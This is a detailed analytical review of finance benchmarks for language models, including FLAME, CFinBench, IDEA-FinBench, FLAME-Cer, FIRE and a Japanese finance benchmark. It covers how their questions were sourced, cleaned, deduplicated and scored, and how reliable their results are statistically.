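A benchmark maker can also write new questions from the facts and methods in a textbook, so that the questions are new even if models have trained on the book. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, built a program called FLAME to do this. It produced 685 questions from a corporate finance textbook and 199 from a personal finance textbook, for about $231 in model fees, or 26 cents per question.

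The program removes the end-of-chapter exercises so that it doesn't reproduce them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then summarises a chapter and lists which ideas depend on which. It works out a solution as a chain of steps, each applying a concept from the chapter to an earlier result, and then writes a question that the chain answers, with four candidate answers and "None of the above". Claude Opus 4.6 checks the steps, the answer and the wrong options. The solution comes first mainly because checking a finished solution is easier than solving the problem from scratch. If a question fails the final check, Gemini gets up to three attempts to repair it before the program discards it. A last filter deletes near-duplicates within each chapter.

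A PhD student in finance then solved a sample of the questions independently, in about 60 hours. This check found no errors in the answer key for 80 randomly chosen corporate finance questions or for 22 personal finance questions. Because the samples are small, the true error rate could still be as high as 3.7 percent for corporate finance and nearly 13 percent for personal finance, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Islam and colleagues cite an error rate of 6.5 percent for MMLU, so the corporate finance set probably has a lower error rate than MMLU, but the personal finance sample is too small to tell.

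The student also checked 73 finance questions on which Gemini or Claude had been marked wrong when they took the test, because strong models tend to disagree with a faulty key. One of the 73 keys was wrong. The check can miss faulty keys because Gemini wrote the questions and Claude approved them. If both models share a misconception, they will agree with the faulty key, and the question won't enter the sample.

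To test for contamination, Islam and colleagues hid one wrong option in each question and asked three models to supply it word for word. A model that can do so has probably memorised the question. The models succeeded much less often on the new questions than on two older finance benchmarks. Islam and colleagues suspect that the few successes on the new questions came from patterns in the options, such as evenly spaced numbers. If the questions leak into training text, the program can write another set.

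A model that writes test questions may have an advantage in answering them, a problem that copied exam questions don't have. Averaged over the 20 corporate finance topics, Gemini and Claude, which wrote the questions, scored about 97 and 93 percent, and GPT-5.4 scored 81. Gemini and Claude may simply be better at finance, but they may also score higher on questions that follow their own way of reasoning. The expert's checks can't detect this advantage, because it could exist even if every answer in the key is correct. A second set of questions from the same textbooks, written by a different model, would help distinguish between these explanations.

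## CFinBench and FIRE: pooling many Chinese certificates

CFinBench has 99,100 questions, about 21 times as many as the first version of FinEval. Nie and colleagues at Huawei built it by gathering practice material for dozens of Chinese exams and processing most of it with software. By comparison, typing questions from print, or having a model write them chapter by chapter, yields a few hundred per subject. The benchmark's 43 categories follow a career in finance, from university subjects to entry certificates, exams for particular job grades and, finally, the law.

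| Group | Categories | Single-choice | Multiple-answer | True-or-false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 11 | 3,302 | 1,889 | 3,915 | 9,106 |
| Qualifications | 8 | 14,604 | 8,879 | 5,905 | 29,388 |
| Job grades | 13 | 18,824 | 13,419 | 9,802 | 42,045 |
| Law | 11 | 7,695 | 5,438 | 5,428 | 18,561 |
| All | 43 | 44,425 | 29,625 | 25,050 | 99,100 |

Nie and colleagues call the job-grade group "financial practice" and present it as a test of whether a model can do the work of, for example, a junior accountant or an asset appraiser. But its questions have the same three formats as the rest, so a high score only shows that a model can answer written questions for that grade. The groups also overlap, since "Tax Law I" and "Tax Law II" in the law group are the names of two papers in the tax consultant exam, which is in the job-grade group. The categories range from 168 questions on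 insurance law to more than 6,600 for junior bank staff.

### Mock exams and internal company exams

Nie and colleagues write in their 2024 preprint that most questions came from mock exams on public websites. Some of the questions on qualifications and job grades came from internal exams at Chinese companies' finance departments. Two of the authors work in Huawei's finance department, which may explain how the team got these exams. The preprint doesn't give the number of questions taken from internal exams.

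In the 2025 conference version, Nie and colleagues instead list mock exams, public books on economics and law, listed companies' announcements and financial reports, and news articles as sources, and they no longer mention internal exams. The questions probably didn't change, because the total is still 99,100 and most models that appear in both versions have the same scores to two decimal places. Financial reports don't normally contain exam questions, so a person or a program must have written some of the questions from these reports, but the conference paper doesn't explain how.

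Once the team released the collection, web crawlers could reach its internal questions, however many there were. The team published the answers to about a fifth of the questions and withheld the rest, which gives the same limited protection as in FinEval.

The copyright status of CFinBench is no clearer than that of FinEval. The team released CFinBench under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the material. They answered "not applicable" to a checklist question in the preprint on whether they had discussed consent from the people whose data they used.

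### Cleaning the files

The team extracted text from PDFs and e-books with the free libraries PyMuPDF and EbookLib, respectively, and took other questions from Word files and web pages. They then dropped single-choice questions with fewer than four options and kept multiple-answer questions only if they had four or five. If a single-choice question had too many options, they removed wrong ones at random. This could damage the question, since an option such as "both A and C" makes no sense once C is removed.

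A small program that recognises languages from short character sequences then removed paragraphs that weren't in Chinese. Other filtering rules deleted garbled text and any line without valid punctuation. The punctuation rule suits ordinary prose, but a row of figures in a balance sheet often has no punctuation, so the rule could remove numbers that a calculation needs, and nobody would notice until someone tried to solve the question.

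### Finding duplicates with MinHash

Comparing every pair in a collection of 100,000 questions takes about five billion comparisons. MinHash avoids most of them by estimating the similarity of two questions *A* and *B*, which is the number of short strings they share divided by the number of different strings in the two together:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The estimate works because a scrambling function, or hash function, is equally likely to give its smallest number to any of the strings in the two questions. The two questions' smallest numbers match exactly when that string occurs in both, so the chance of a match is *J*.

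Suppose one question has 40 strings and another has 44, and they share 36. Together they have 48 different strings, so *J* is 36/48 = 0.75. With 128 hash functions, about 96 of the 128 smallest numbers should match, give or take five. To avoid comparing every pair, a program can split the 128 numbers into 32 blocks of four and compare only questions that agree on a whole block. The chance that two questions agree on at least one block is

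$$1-(1-J^4)^{32}$$

This is almost 100 percent for the pair above, and only 5 percent for two questions with a similarity of 0.2.

Nie and colleagues don't report their string length or the similarity threshold for treating two questions as duplicates. These settings matter because exam questions often differ by very little. "Which statement is correct?" and "Which statement is incorrect?" differ by one character in Chinese and have opposite answers, and two tax calculations may differ only in their figures. A loose threshold removes such questions as duplicates, while a strict one keeps questions that test the same rule in different words.

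The team removed duplicates within the collection, then removed questions that also appeared in earlier Chinese benchmarks, including FinEval and FinanceIQ. This excludes some of the questions that developers are most likely to have seen. But it doesn't check for overlap with training text, which may contain the same mock exams from the original websites.

### Shuffling options and rewording questions

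To counter contamination, Nie and colleagues next shuffled the options of some questions at random. In others, they used "farthest option swapping", which swaps the right answer with the wrong option farthest from it. An answer at A or B moves to D, and an answer at C or D moves to A.

Both methods work against a model that has memorized only the letter of the right answer, but not against one that has memorized its text. Swapping also leaves every right answer at A or D, which the team doesn't discuss. If half of the single-choice questions were swapped and the rest randomly shuffled, three quarters of the right answers would be at A or D, and a model that always chose A would score about 37 percent instead of 25. The actual proportions are unknown, and later shuffling could remove this pattern.

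After moving the options, the team had GPT-4 reword the questions. One question describes a company whose articles require nine directors but which has only five on 25 April 2015. Chinese law requires a special shareholders' meeting within two months when a board falls below two thirds of its proper size, so the right option was to hold one before 25 June. In the new version, the right option moved from A to D and requires a meeting within two months of 25 April. This is closer to the wording of the law, and the model no longer has to work out the date.

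GPT-4 also changed the meaning of a wrong option, replacing the claim that the company may choose not to hold a meeting with the claim that it need not add directors. The original is plainly false, but the new one is debatable. The law at the time required a company of this type to have at least five directors, so the shareholders could arguably have reduced the number in the articles instead of filling the seats. Nie and colleagues present this pair as an example of rewording that preserves the meaning.

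The team had too many single-choice questions and too few true-or-false ones, so it also used GPT-4 to turn some single-choice questions into true-or-false statements. One question asks on what basis economists divide government spending into purchases and transfers, and the right answer is whether the government gets something directly in return. GPT-4 wrote a statement using a wrong option, the statistics used in preparing budgets, so the answer to the new item is "wrong". Such an item tests only one of the four options, and a guesser gets it right half the time. Questions that ask for the best answer may also convert poorly, because a weaker option can be partly true and hard to call false on its own.

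Rewording is a better defence than shuffling because a model can no longer rely on having seen the exact text. It's also the step most likely to add errors, as the question about directors suggests. Comparing models' scores on the original and reworded questions would measure the benefit directly, but Nie and colleagues report no such test. They also tested GPT-4, which may find its own wording easier, though it didn't get the highest score.

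### How carefully people checked

The conference paper describes the human checks in more detail than the preprint. More than ten people with a financial background reviewed the reworded questions. In about two months they discarded about 20,000, accepted 70,000 and set aside 35,000 whose answers they couldn't settle quickly. They spent another month on these and kept about 30,000, then checked a random sample over ten days.

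The reviewers therefore rejected about 25,000 of 125,000 questions, or one in five, which shows that the checks had some effect and that the earlier steps had left many faults. Ten people working 42 days would each have had to check about 300 questions a day, which leaves roughly a minute and a half for each. That's enough time to spot a garbled sentence, but not to work through a tax calculation or look up an amended law. The conference paper doesn't report how many errors the final sample contained, which is the figure a user of the benchmark most needs.

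### The scoring rule

Nie and colleagues calculate a separate percentage for each of the three formats and combine them:

$$\text{final} = 0.4\,S + 0.4\,M + 0.2\,T$$

Here *S* is the score on single-choice questions, *M* on multiple-answer questions and *T* on true-or-false questions. True-or-false questions have the lowest weight because models usually score higher on them. On a multiple-answer question, a model gets 0 if it names any wrong option. Otherwise its score is the fraction of the right options it names. If the right answer is B and C, answering "B and C" scores 1, "B" scores 0.5, and "B, C and D" scores 0.

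Consistent scoring can be shown with a hypothetical model that scores 60 percent on single-choice questions and 70 percent on true-or-false ones. It gets full credit on 30 of every 100 multiple-answer questions, half credit on 20 and none on 50, so *M* is 30 + 10 = 40 percent. Its final score is 0.4 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 + 0.2 × 70 = 54 percent. The same model would get about 60 percent on the subjects group if every question in it counted equally, because that group has so many true-or-false questions.

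Partial credit also raises the chance level. If a multiple-answer question has *k* options, *r* of them right, a guesser who names just one is right with probability *r*/*k* and then earns 1/*r*. The expected credit is therefore 1/*k*, however many options are right. With four or five options, that is 20 to 25 percent, whereas guessing the exact combination would succeed less than 10 percent of the time. Overall, random guessing earns between 28 and 30 percent. Llama2-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, scored 29.3 percent, which is no better than guessing.

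The overall score is the unweighted average of the four groups' scores, so each question on a university subject counts more than four times as much as a question on a job grade.

### Scores in 2024 and 2025

In the preprint, Yi1.5-34B, a Chinese open-weight model, scored highest of the 50 models, with 60.16 percent when given three worked examples. GPT-4 scored 54.7 percent in the same setting and 55.8 percent with no examples. The conference version added newer models, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scored highest, with 66.02 percent. GPT-4's scores rose by about two points, probably because the team used a newer version of the model.

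Both sets of results come from answer-only prompts, and the team cut off each answer at 64 tokens, or word fragments, so the models had no room to reason. The team also tried step-by-step prompting with three models on the multiple-answer questions. GPT-4 stayed near 48 percent, while Qwen-14B fell from 36.5 to 27.7 percent. If the 64-token limit also applied to these runs, it would have cut the models' reasoning short. Either way, the models predate those that reason at length by default, so the 66 percent reflects only what models of that time could do.

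With nearly 80,000 test questions, the sampling error of the overall score is only about 0.2 points. Having this many questions doesn't reduce errors in the answer key, which push every model's score in much the same direction.

Nie and colleagues argue that CFinBench is harder than FinEval and better at telling models apart. It's certainly harder. Yi1.5-34B scored 86.8 percent on FinEval, and GPT-4 scored 68.6. But the second claim doesn't fit their own figures, because the scores of the seven models they tested on both benchmarks span 25 points on FinEval and less than 17 on CFinBench.

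Part of the extra difficulty comes from the format. GPT-4 scored 47 percent on multiple-answer questions, which implies about 60 percent on the other two formats, so the multiple-answer questions account for roughly 5 of the 14 points between its two results. It is harder to explain why Yi led GPT-4 by 18 points on FinEval but only 5.5 on CFinBench, since both benchmarks test Chinese finance. Yi may have trained on FinEval's questions or on the mock exams they came from, in which case removing duplicates and rewording helped. It may also have been weaker on the multiple-answer format. Yi's scores by format would help to decide between these explanations.

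### Half a million questions on the open web

*Financial Knowledge Large Language Model* (Yang, Xu and Qi, 2024) describes IDEA-FinBench, a smaller benchmark with 2,616 questions for the Chinese CPA exam and 2,001 for the first two levels of the CFA. The CPA questions came from a Chinese exam-preparation website and include both mock questions and past ones that the exam's organisers had released. The team found no central source for CFA questions and collected them from various individuals and companies, so their origin is as uncertain as that of the "CFA-like" questions in FINESSE-Bench.

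GPT-4 scored 84.3 percent on CFA Level I and 62.4 percent on single-answer CPA questions. Yi-6B, a far smaller Chinese model, scored 64.4 percent on the same CPA questions but only 60.5 percent on CFA Level I. The team published the answers to most of the test questions to help other researchers work faster, but this also makes it easy to train models on the test.

Yang and colleagues also collected about 500,000 Chinese finance exam questions from the internet as training material. About 337,000 remained after they removed duplicates, more than three times as many as in CFinBench, and most had an answer and an explanation. They fine-tuned Yi-34B-Chat on material from this collection. The resulting model scored 78.7 percent on the single-answer CPA questions, 16 points above GPT-4, but it scored 9 points below GPT-4 on the first CFA level. The training probably taught the model a good deal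 of Chinese accounting, but a collection of that size may also include some of the benchmark's own CPA questions.

They found duplicates with a cruder method than MinHash. They kept only the Chinese characters of each question and treated two questions as the same if the first 30 matched. Different questions about one case usually open with the same paragraph, so this method would delete all but one of them. It would also miss a copy with a new opening phrase.

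### FLAME-Cer and the questions in FIRE

In *FLAME*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025), at Renmin University of China in Beijing, pooled about 16,000 questions from 14 certificates, including the CPA, CFA, FRM and the Chinese actuarial exams. These questions form FLAME-Cer, the exam part of their benchmark. They write that people reviewed every question, but they don't name the sources. The benchmark is unrelated to the program, also called FLAME, that Islam and colleagues built to write questions from textbooks.

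The review missed an error in one of their printed examples. The question is about the value of a contract to sell a bond in a year's time for 960 yuan. The bond now costs 950 yuan and pays 50 yuan after six months and again after twelve. The question gives interest rates of 9 percent for 6 months and 10 percent for "22" months, which should be 12. With that correction, the payments are worth 50e<sup>−0.045</sup> + 50e<sup>−0.1</sup> = 93.0 yuan today and the sale price is worth 960e<sup>−0.1</sup> = 868.6 yuan. The seller's contract is therefore worth 868.6 + 93.0 − 950, or about 11.7 yuan, which matches the answer key. A model that took the misprint literally could be marked wrong.

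Baichuan4-Finance, a Chinese finance model, led with an average of 93.6 percent, followed by Qwen2.5-72B with 88.2. GPT-4o got 78.2 percent, but it probably answered different questions. Its scores and those of two other commercial models are consistent with a test of 399 questions per exam, or 215 for the actuarial exam, while the scores of the other three models are consistent with larger sets. All six models did worst on the actuarial exam, where Baichuan4-Finance got 66.5 percent.

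FIRE (*Financial Intelligence and Reasoning Evaluation*, February 2026) covers the same 14 certificates with about 14,000 questions. Zhang, Wu and colleagues built it at Du Xiaoman, the company behind FinanceIQ, with partners at Tsinghua and Renmin universities. They describe the exam questions as up to date and the answers as verified, but don't explain where the questions came from or who verified the answers.

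Most of the exam questions in FIRE probably came from FLAME-Cer. The two papers share an author, and their published scores are consistent with the same number of questions in several exams: 215 for actuaries, 448 for information systems auditors, 467 for risk managers and 525 for management accountants. If so, the questions were at least a year old when the models were tested for FIRE, and any misprints in FLAME-Cer may remain.

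Models improved on the same actuarial questions between FLAME-Cer and FIRE. The best score in FLAME-Cer was 66.5 percent, while ten of the 14 models in FIRE scored above 88. Two strong models scored much lower in FIRE, Claude 4.5 Sonnet at 69.8 percent and Qwen3 Max at 65.9, perhaps because the team ran them without extended reasoning, which matters more for long calculations than for questions about rules.

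FIRE's results also distinguish knowledge of national rules from general financial skill. GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, scored 91.2 percent on the actuarial exam and about 86 on the CFA and FRM, but only 54.9 on the Chinese CPA exam. ByteDance's much smaller Seed-OSS-36B scored 88.4 percent on the CPA exam and 83.5 on the FRM.

### Do exam scores predict scores on business tasks?

FIRE's second part has 3,000 questions based on business tasks such as judging a credit risk, designing an insurance product or answering a customer's complaint. The team planned them using a grid of 17 lines of business and four kinds of work. A program marks 1,000 of the questions by checking for an exact match with a reference answer. The other 2,000 are open-ended, and each has its own marking guide. Several language models drafted each guide, another model combined the drafts, and experts corrected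 the result and tried it on sample answers.

A grader model, which Zhang, Wu and colleagues trained on human marks, then applies the guides on a scale from 1 to 5. On 330 test answers for which the human markers all agreed, its marks differed from theirs by 0.755 points on average, compared with 0.814 for Gemini 3 Pro, the best general model the researchers tried as a grader. Three quarters of a point is a large error on a five-point scale, but such errors tend to cancel out over thousands of answers unless the grader consistently favours a certain style.

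| Model | Exams (%) | Rank | Business tasks (%) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XuanYuan 4.0 (Du Xiaoman) | 92.15 | 1 | 79.08 | 1 |
| Doubao Seed-1.6 | 91.78 | 2 | 77.15 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 91.43 | 3 | 75.72 | 5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 87.55 | 4 | 76.34 | 4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.31 | 5 | 74.35 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86.10 | 6 | 75.65 | 6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 85.95 | 7 | 74.19 | 8 |
| Qwen3 Max | 85.88 | 8 | 73.52 | 10 |
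| Dianjin-R1 | 84.13 | 9 | 65.24 | 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.00 | 10 | 77.46 | 2 |
| GLM 4.6 | 81.70 | 11 | 73.91 | 9 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 79.01 | 12 | 70.22 | 12 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 68.94 | 13 | 71.95 | 11 |
| XuanYuan-FinX1 | 60.10 | 14 | 64.90 | 14 |

Zhang, Wu and colleagues conclude from lower scores on the business tasks that success in exams doesn't carry over to real financial work. That comparison is weak because the exam score is the share of right answers, while the business score combines exact matches with marks out of five. The published scores for the trust business, for example, fit 34 questions marked in steps of 25 percent, as if 4 out of 5 counted as 75 percent. Good answers would score well below 90 percent on such a scale.

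Rankings are a fairer basis for comparison. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. For *n* models, where *d<sub>i</sub>* is the difference between model *i*'s two ranks, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The squared differences in the table add up to 102, so the rank correlation is 1 − 612/2730, or 0.78. Exam rank predicts rank on the business tasks fairly well, with one large exception. GPT-5.2 ranked tenth on the exams but second on the business tasks, which accounts for 64 of the 102. Without GPT-5.2, the correlation among the remaining 13 models is 0.94. GPT-5.2 seems weaker on Chinese regulation than competing models, which matters less when the task supplies the documents or mainly requires good analysis and writing.

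The agreement comes mostly from the top and bottom of the table. Among the eight models with exam scores between 81 and 88 percent, the correlation is only 0.36. Several are within a point or two of one another on the business tasks, so a slightly different set of questions could have reordered them. An exam score would help a bank rule out the weakest models but would be a poor way to choose among these eight.

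XuanYuan 4.0's first place needs separate caution because Du Xiaoman makes the model, helped to write the questions and trained the grader. It also trained XuanYuan 4.0 on financial tasks from its own business, which may resemble the business tasks in FIRE. Some of the model's lead over Seed-OSS-36B, which shares its base model, may be real skill from that training. Independent markers could test this by grading answers to the 2,000 open-ended questions without knowing which model wrote each one.

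## The 2024 Japanese benchmark: securities, audit and financial planning questions

Hirano (2024), in *Construction of a Japanese Financial Benchmark for Large Language Models*, introduced a benchmark of five tasks, averaged into one score, because no benchmark yet covered finance in Japanese. Hirano works at Preferred Networks, a Tokyo company that also develops language models. Four of the tasks come from exams. In the fifth, chabsa, the model judges whether a sentence from a company's securities report is positive or negative about a given word. Two of the exam tasks have only 38 and 57 questions, so luck in the choice of questions can affect their scores much more than those of CFinBench, which is so large that luck hardly matters.

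### The four exam tasks

The cma_basics task tests basic knowledge of securities analysis. The organisers of Japan's securities analyst exam don't publish official past papers, so Hirano crawled sample questions from the web. The questions are multiple-choice, like those in the exam's first round, but they don't come from either of its two rounds. One asks which of four statements about the Japanese economy is wrong. The wrong one is that the Bank of Japan runs fiscal policy, when it runs monetary policy. Hirano deleted questions with figures, but doesn't report how many, and converted tables to markdown, a plain-text format.

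The audit task, cpa_audit, has 398 real questions from the first stage of the Japanese CPA exam, where auditing is one of four subjects. Hirano reused them from *Can ChatGPT pass the JCPA exam?* (Masuda, Nakagawa and Hoshino, 2023). The official audit paper for the first sitting of 2023, *監査論* ("Audit Theory"), from Japan's financial regulator, the FSA (2023), has 20 questions worth five points each and lasts an hour. At that length, the task is two questions short of twenty papers' worth, and Hirano mentions no deletions.

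The financial planning task, fp2, uses questions from the second-grade exams held from May 2021 to September 2023, taken from the Japan FP Association's website. It again leaves out questions with figures. The scores are consistent with a total of 475 questions. The eight written exams in that period had 60 questions each, so only about five were removed. The task doesn't include the practical test that candidates must also take.

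The security_sales_1 task has 29 four-option questions and 28 true-or-false questions, which Hirano crawled from practice exams and sample questions for the first-class securities representative exam. Hirano warns that their structure and difficulty differ somewhat from those of the official exam, whose multiple-choice questions have five options. One true-or-false item states that a representative may perform all judicial acts for the firm in buying and selling securities. The word "judicial" makes this false, because the law covers only acts outside court.

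Nearly all of this material was on the open web before Hirano collected it, so a model may have learned from the original pages even though the project's rules forbid developers to train on the benchmark. The questions also go out of date. Sugiura and colleagues note that the exam papers in earlier Japanese benchmarks date from 2013 to 2023. Unlike their prompts, Hirano's printed prompts don't give the date of each exam.

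Reuse permission is clearer for the audit questions than for most material in the Chinese benchmarks. The CPA exam's public website allows reuse with attribution, and Masuda and colleagues gave Hirano permission to include their collection. Hirano's paper doesn't discuss permission for the other three exam tasks.

### Chance levels from the option counts

The audit task has 360 questions with six options and 38 with five. A guesser can expect 360/6 = 60 correct answers from the first group and 38/5 = 7.6 from the second:

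$$\frac{60 + 7.6}{398} = 0.1698$$

This is the 16.98 percent that Hirano reports. For security_sales_1, the guesser can expect 29/4 = 7.25 correct answers on the four-option questions and 28/2 = 14 on the true-or-false ones:

$$\frac{7.25 + 14}{57} = 0.3728$$

The other two exam tasks have four options throughout, so their chance level is 25 percent.

These differences make raw scores hard to compare across tasks. One way to adjust is to subtract the chance score from the model's score, then divide by the difference between full marks and chance. GPT-4 scored 70.2 percent on the securities questions, which adjusts to (70.2 − 37.3)/(100 − 37.3), or 52 percent. Its 50.3 percent on financial planning adjusts to 34 percent. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, scored 18.1 percent on the audit questions, which adjusts to only 1 percent.

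### Two ways of reading an answer

Hirano scored the open-weight models without letting them write anything. At each step, a language model gives every possible next word or word fragment a probability. The scoring program gives the model the question and its options, looks up the probability of each option, and records the highest:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a \in \{A,B,C,D\}} P(a \mid \text{prompt})$$

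Suppose a model gives a probability of 40 percent to "The" as its next word, 15 percent to B, 12 percent to D, 5 percent to A and 3 percent to C. If it wrote freely, it would probably start a sentence, but the program records B because it is the most probable answer letter. This method always produces a valid answer, so it suits models that have had no training in following instructions. It also leaves no room for reasoning, so on an audit question the model must judge several statements and choose the right combination in one step.

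For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Hirano counted the first option mentioned in the model's reply as its answer. This works well when the reply is a single letter, but if the reply explains why A is wrong before choosing C, the program records A. A human candidate can't get credit by listing several options, because the FSA's instructions say that marking more than one makes the answer wrong. Hirano also counted a question as wrong when the service's content filter blocked the reply.

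The GPT scores and the open-weight scores therefore measure slightly different things. GPT-4 could write out some reasoning before its answer, but the scoring rule would penalise it if that reasoning named another option first.

Neither method tests whether a model can write a useful explanation. Hirano and Imajo (2025) later built a separate benchmark for that, *pfmt-bench-fin-ja*, with 360 questions in 12 categories and multi-turn conversations.

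### Choosing the best prompt for each model

Small changes in the wording of a prompt can change a model's score a lot. Hirano therefore prepared several prompts for each task, tried them with zero to four worked examples, and used the best combination for each open-weight model in the final results. To save money, Hirano tested the OpenAI models with one standard prompt and no examples.

Choosing the prompt on the same questions that produce the final score is like letting a student sit an exam many times and reporting the best mark. Hirano acknowledges that this resembles training on the test but defends it as fair, because there were few prompts and a person could easily pick the most suitable one for a model. The second reason is partly convincing, since people who use a model at work also adjust their prompts. But they can't know in advance which prompt will suit the next 38 questions.

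Choosing the best of several combinations can raise a score substantially, even for a model that guesses at random. On the 38 questions of cma_basics, such a model would average 25 percent, with a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75 / 38) = 0.070, or 7.0 points. If a researcher tries 20 combinations whose results vary independently, the best will on average score about 1.87 standard errors above the mean, or 25 + 1.87 × 7.0 = 38 percent. Real combinations aren't independent, so the gain would be smaller.

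Hirano's results look much like this at the lower end. Of the 61 models in the printed table, 28 scored between 31.6 and 39.5 percent on cma_basics, and none scored lower. Hirano left some weak models out of the table, but if the weak models that remained had been guessing on a single prompt, about half of them should have scored below 25 percent. The project later changed its evaluation policy. Its public leaderboard now lists one prompt for each model and seems to use no worked examples. Under the new policy, llm-jp-13b, a Japanese open-weight model, dropped from 39.5 to 21.1 percent on this task, or from 15 correct answers to 8.

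The effect also appears in nekomata-14b, which the Japanese company Rinna made by training Alibaba's Qwen-14B further on Japanese text. The model has scores for three settings, and the averages include the chabsa task.

| Setting for nekomata-14b | Average | cma_basics | cpa_audit | fp2 | security_sales_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best prompt, up to four examples | 56.0 | 63.2 | 25.1 | 42.5 | 59.6 |
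| One prompt chosen for the model, later leaderboard | 50.5 | 63.2 | 20.6 | 31.8 | 50.9 |
| Default prompt, no examples | 43.4 | 47.4 | 16.1 | 33.9 | 45.6 |

Part of the drop may come from losing the worked examples rather than from less luck. Either way, the first and last rows differ by 13 points, more than the gap between GPT-4 and nekomata-14b in the 2024 paper. The original procedure also understated GPT-4's lead, because GPT-4 had only one attempt. GPT-4 led Qwen-72B by 3.9 points in the paper and by 7.0 points on the later leaderboard.

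Choosing the prompt on some questions and scoring the model on others would be cleaner. Hirano could have used one of the eight financial planning papers to choose the prompt and the other seven to score the model. Splitting cma_basics the same way would leave too few questions to be useful.

### The 2024 scores

The paper's scores describe models from 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest.

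| Model | cma_basics | cpa_audit | fp2 | security_sales_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-32k | 81.6 | 37.4 | 50.7 | 68.4 |
| GPT-4 | 78.9 | 37.7 | 50.3 | 70.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.3 | 36.2 | 50.9 | 66.7 |
| Qwen-72B | 78.9 | 32.9 | 40.0 | 66.7 |
| Qwen-14B-Chat | 65.8 | 22.4 | 32.4 | 61.4 |
| Llama-2-70B | 57.9 | 20.9 | 30.3 | 52.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.6 | 18.1 | 29.3 | 61.4 |
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 17.0 | 25.0 | 37.3 |

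GPT-4 scored near 80 percent on the basic securities questions but below 38 percent on auditing, and it would have failed the financial planning exam, where the pass mark is 60 percent. Hirano concluded that the tasks together separate models at every level, because chabsa distinguishes among weak models, cma_basics and security_sales_1 among middling ones, and the audit and financial planning tasks among the strongest. The benchmark ranked models in mostly the same order as a general Japanese leaderboard.

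The small number of questions in the tasks limits this conclusion. The cma_basics task has 38 questions, so each is worth 2.63 percentage points. GPT-4-32k, a version of GPT-4 that accepts longer texts, got 31 questions right, GPT-4 and Qwen-72B got 30 each, and GPT-4 Turbo got 29. The standard error for 31 out of 38 is √(0.816 × 0.184 / 38) = 0.063, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 69 to 94 percent.

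Even the question-by-question comparison that Miller recommends can't show that a gap of five questions or fewer is statistically significant. It can separate two models only through questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If the models are equally good, each of these questions is like a coin toss. With five such questions, the chance that one model gets all of them right is 2 × (1/2)<sup>5</sup>, or 6.25 percent, which is above the usual 5 percent threshold for significance. With six, the chance is 3.1 percent, so a gap of six questions is significant only if the lower-scoring model never beats the other.

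On cma_basics, five questions are worth 13.2 points, so the order of GPT-4-32k, GPT-4, Qwen-72B and GPT-4 Turbo is not meaningful. Even Qwen-14B-Chat, with 25 correct answers, is too close to GPT-4's 30 to separate the two. The ten-question gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 is probably real. On security_sales_1, where five questions are worth 8.8 points, GPT-4 got only five more right than GPT-3.5, which is also too few to separate them. Differences are clearer on the longer tasks, such as fp2, where GPT-4 got 85 more questions right than Qwen-14B-Chat.

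The average score is also noisy, because Hirano gives all five tasks the same weight regardless of how many questions they have. One extra correct answer on cma_basics raises a model's average by 0.53 points, while one on fp2 raises it by 0.04. GPT-4-32k leads GPT-4 by 0.2 points on average, less than one cma_basics question is worth. The standard error of GPT-4's average is about 1.9 points, and almost 90 percent of the variance comes from cma_basics and security_sales_1, which together have 95 of the 968 questions.

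### Small gains from financial training

Developers used the benchmark to test whether extra training on financial text helps, but its small tasks made the results hard to interpret. In *Construction of Domain-specified Japanese Large Language Model for Finance through Continual Pre-training*, Hirano and Imajo (2024) trained nekomata-14b further on about 370 million tokens from sources such as central bank speeches and company reports. With default prompts and no examples, the model's average score rose from 43.4 to 47.2.

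Converted to question counts, the scores show that the tuned model got two more questions right on cma_basics (20 instead of 18), six more on security_sales_1 (32 instead of 26), twelve more on fp2 and one more on auditing, where both versions scored slightly below chance. The eight extra correct answers on the two smallest tasks, cma_basics and security_sales_1, account for 83 percent of the gain in the average.

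Hirano and Imajo write that the overall difference isn't statistically significant, but they consider it meaningful that the tuned model did better on all five tasks. That argument has some value, because if the training had no effect and each task were equally likely to go up or down, all five would go up only about 3 percent of the time. But it supports only the claim that the training probably helped a little, not a gain of any particular size. The ±8.2 points they report for cma_basics is one standard error, not a 95 percent interval.

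*JaFIn* (2024) presents a set of Japanese questions and instructions for teaching models about finance. After training on it, a model with 3.6 billion parameters improved notably on cma_basics and security_sales_1 but did worse on chabsa and fp2. The notable gains came on the two tasks where a handful of questions can move the score by 10 points.

### Auditing and retrieval

If most audit questions have the form of the printed example, GPT-4's 37.7 percent is about what a model that judges individual statements with 70 percent accuracy would score. The low audit scores therefore don't mean that GPT-4 knew almost nothing about auditing. The example gives four statements and asks which two are right, and its six options are all the possible pairs. A model that judges each statement correctly 70 percent of the time, with independent errors, gets all four right in 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or 24 percent,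 of questions. In another 41 percent it misjudges exactly one statement, which leaves three possible pairs. Guessing among them succeeds a third of the time and adds 14 points. Lucky guesses after two mistakes add about one more, for a total of 39 percent.

That is still far from enough to pass. Wallace (2023), in *ChatGPT は公認会計士試験に合格できるか？*, tested ChatGPT for the audit firm RSM Seiwa on the 2021 first-stage papers of the certified public accountant exam, expecting it to pass as it had other exams, but it failed. Hirano reports that Masuda and colleagues reached a passing level on the audit questions only by combining GPT-4 with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds passages related to the question in a collection of documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers.

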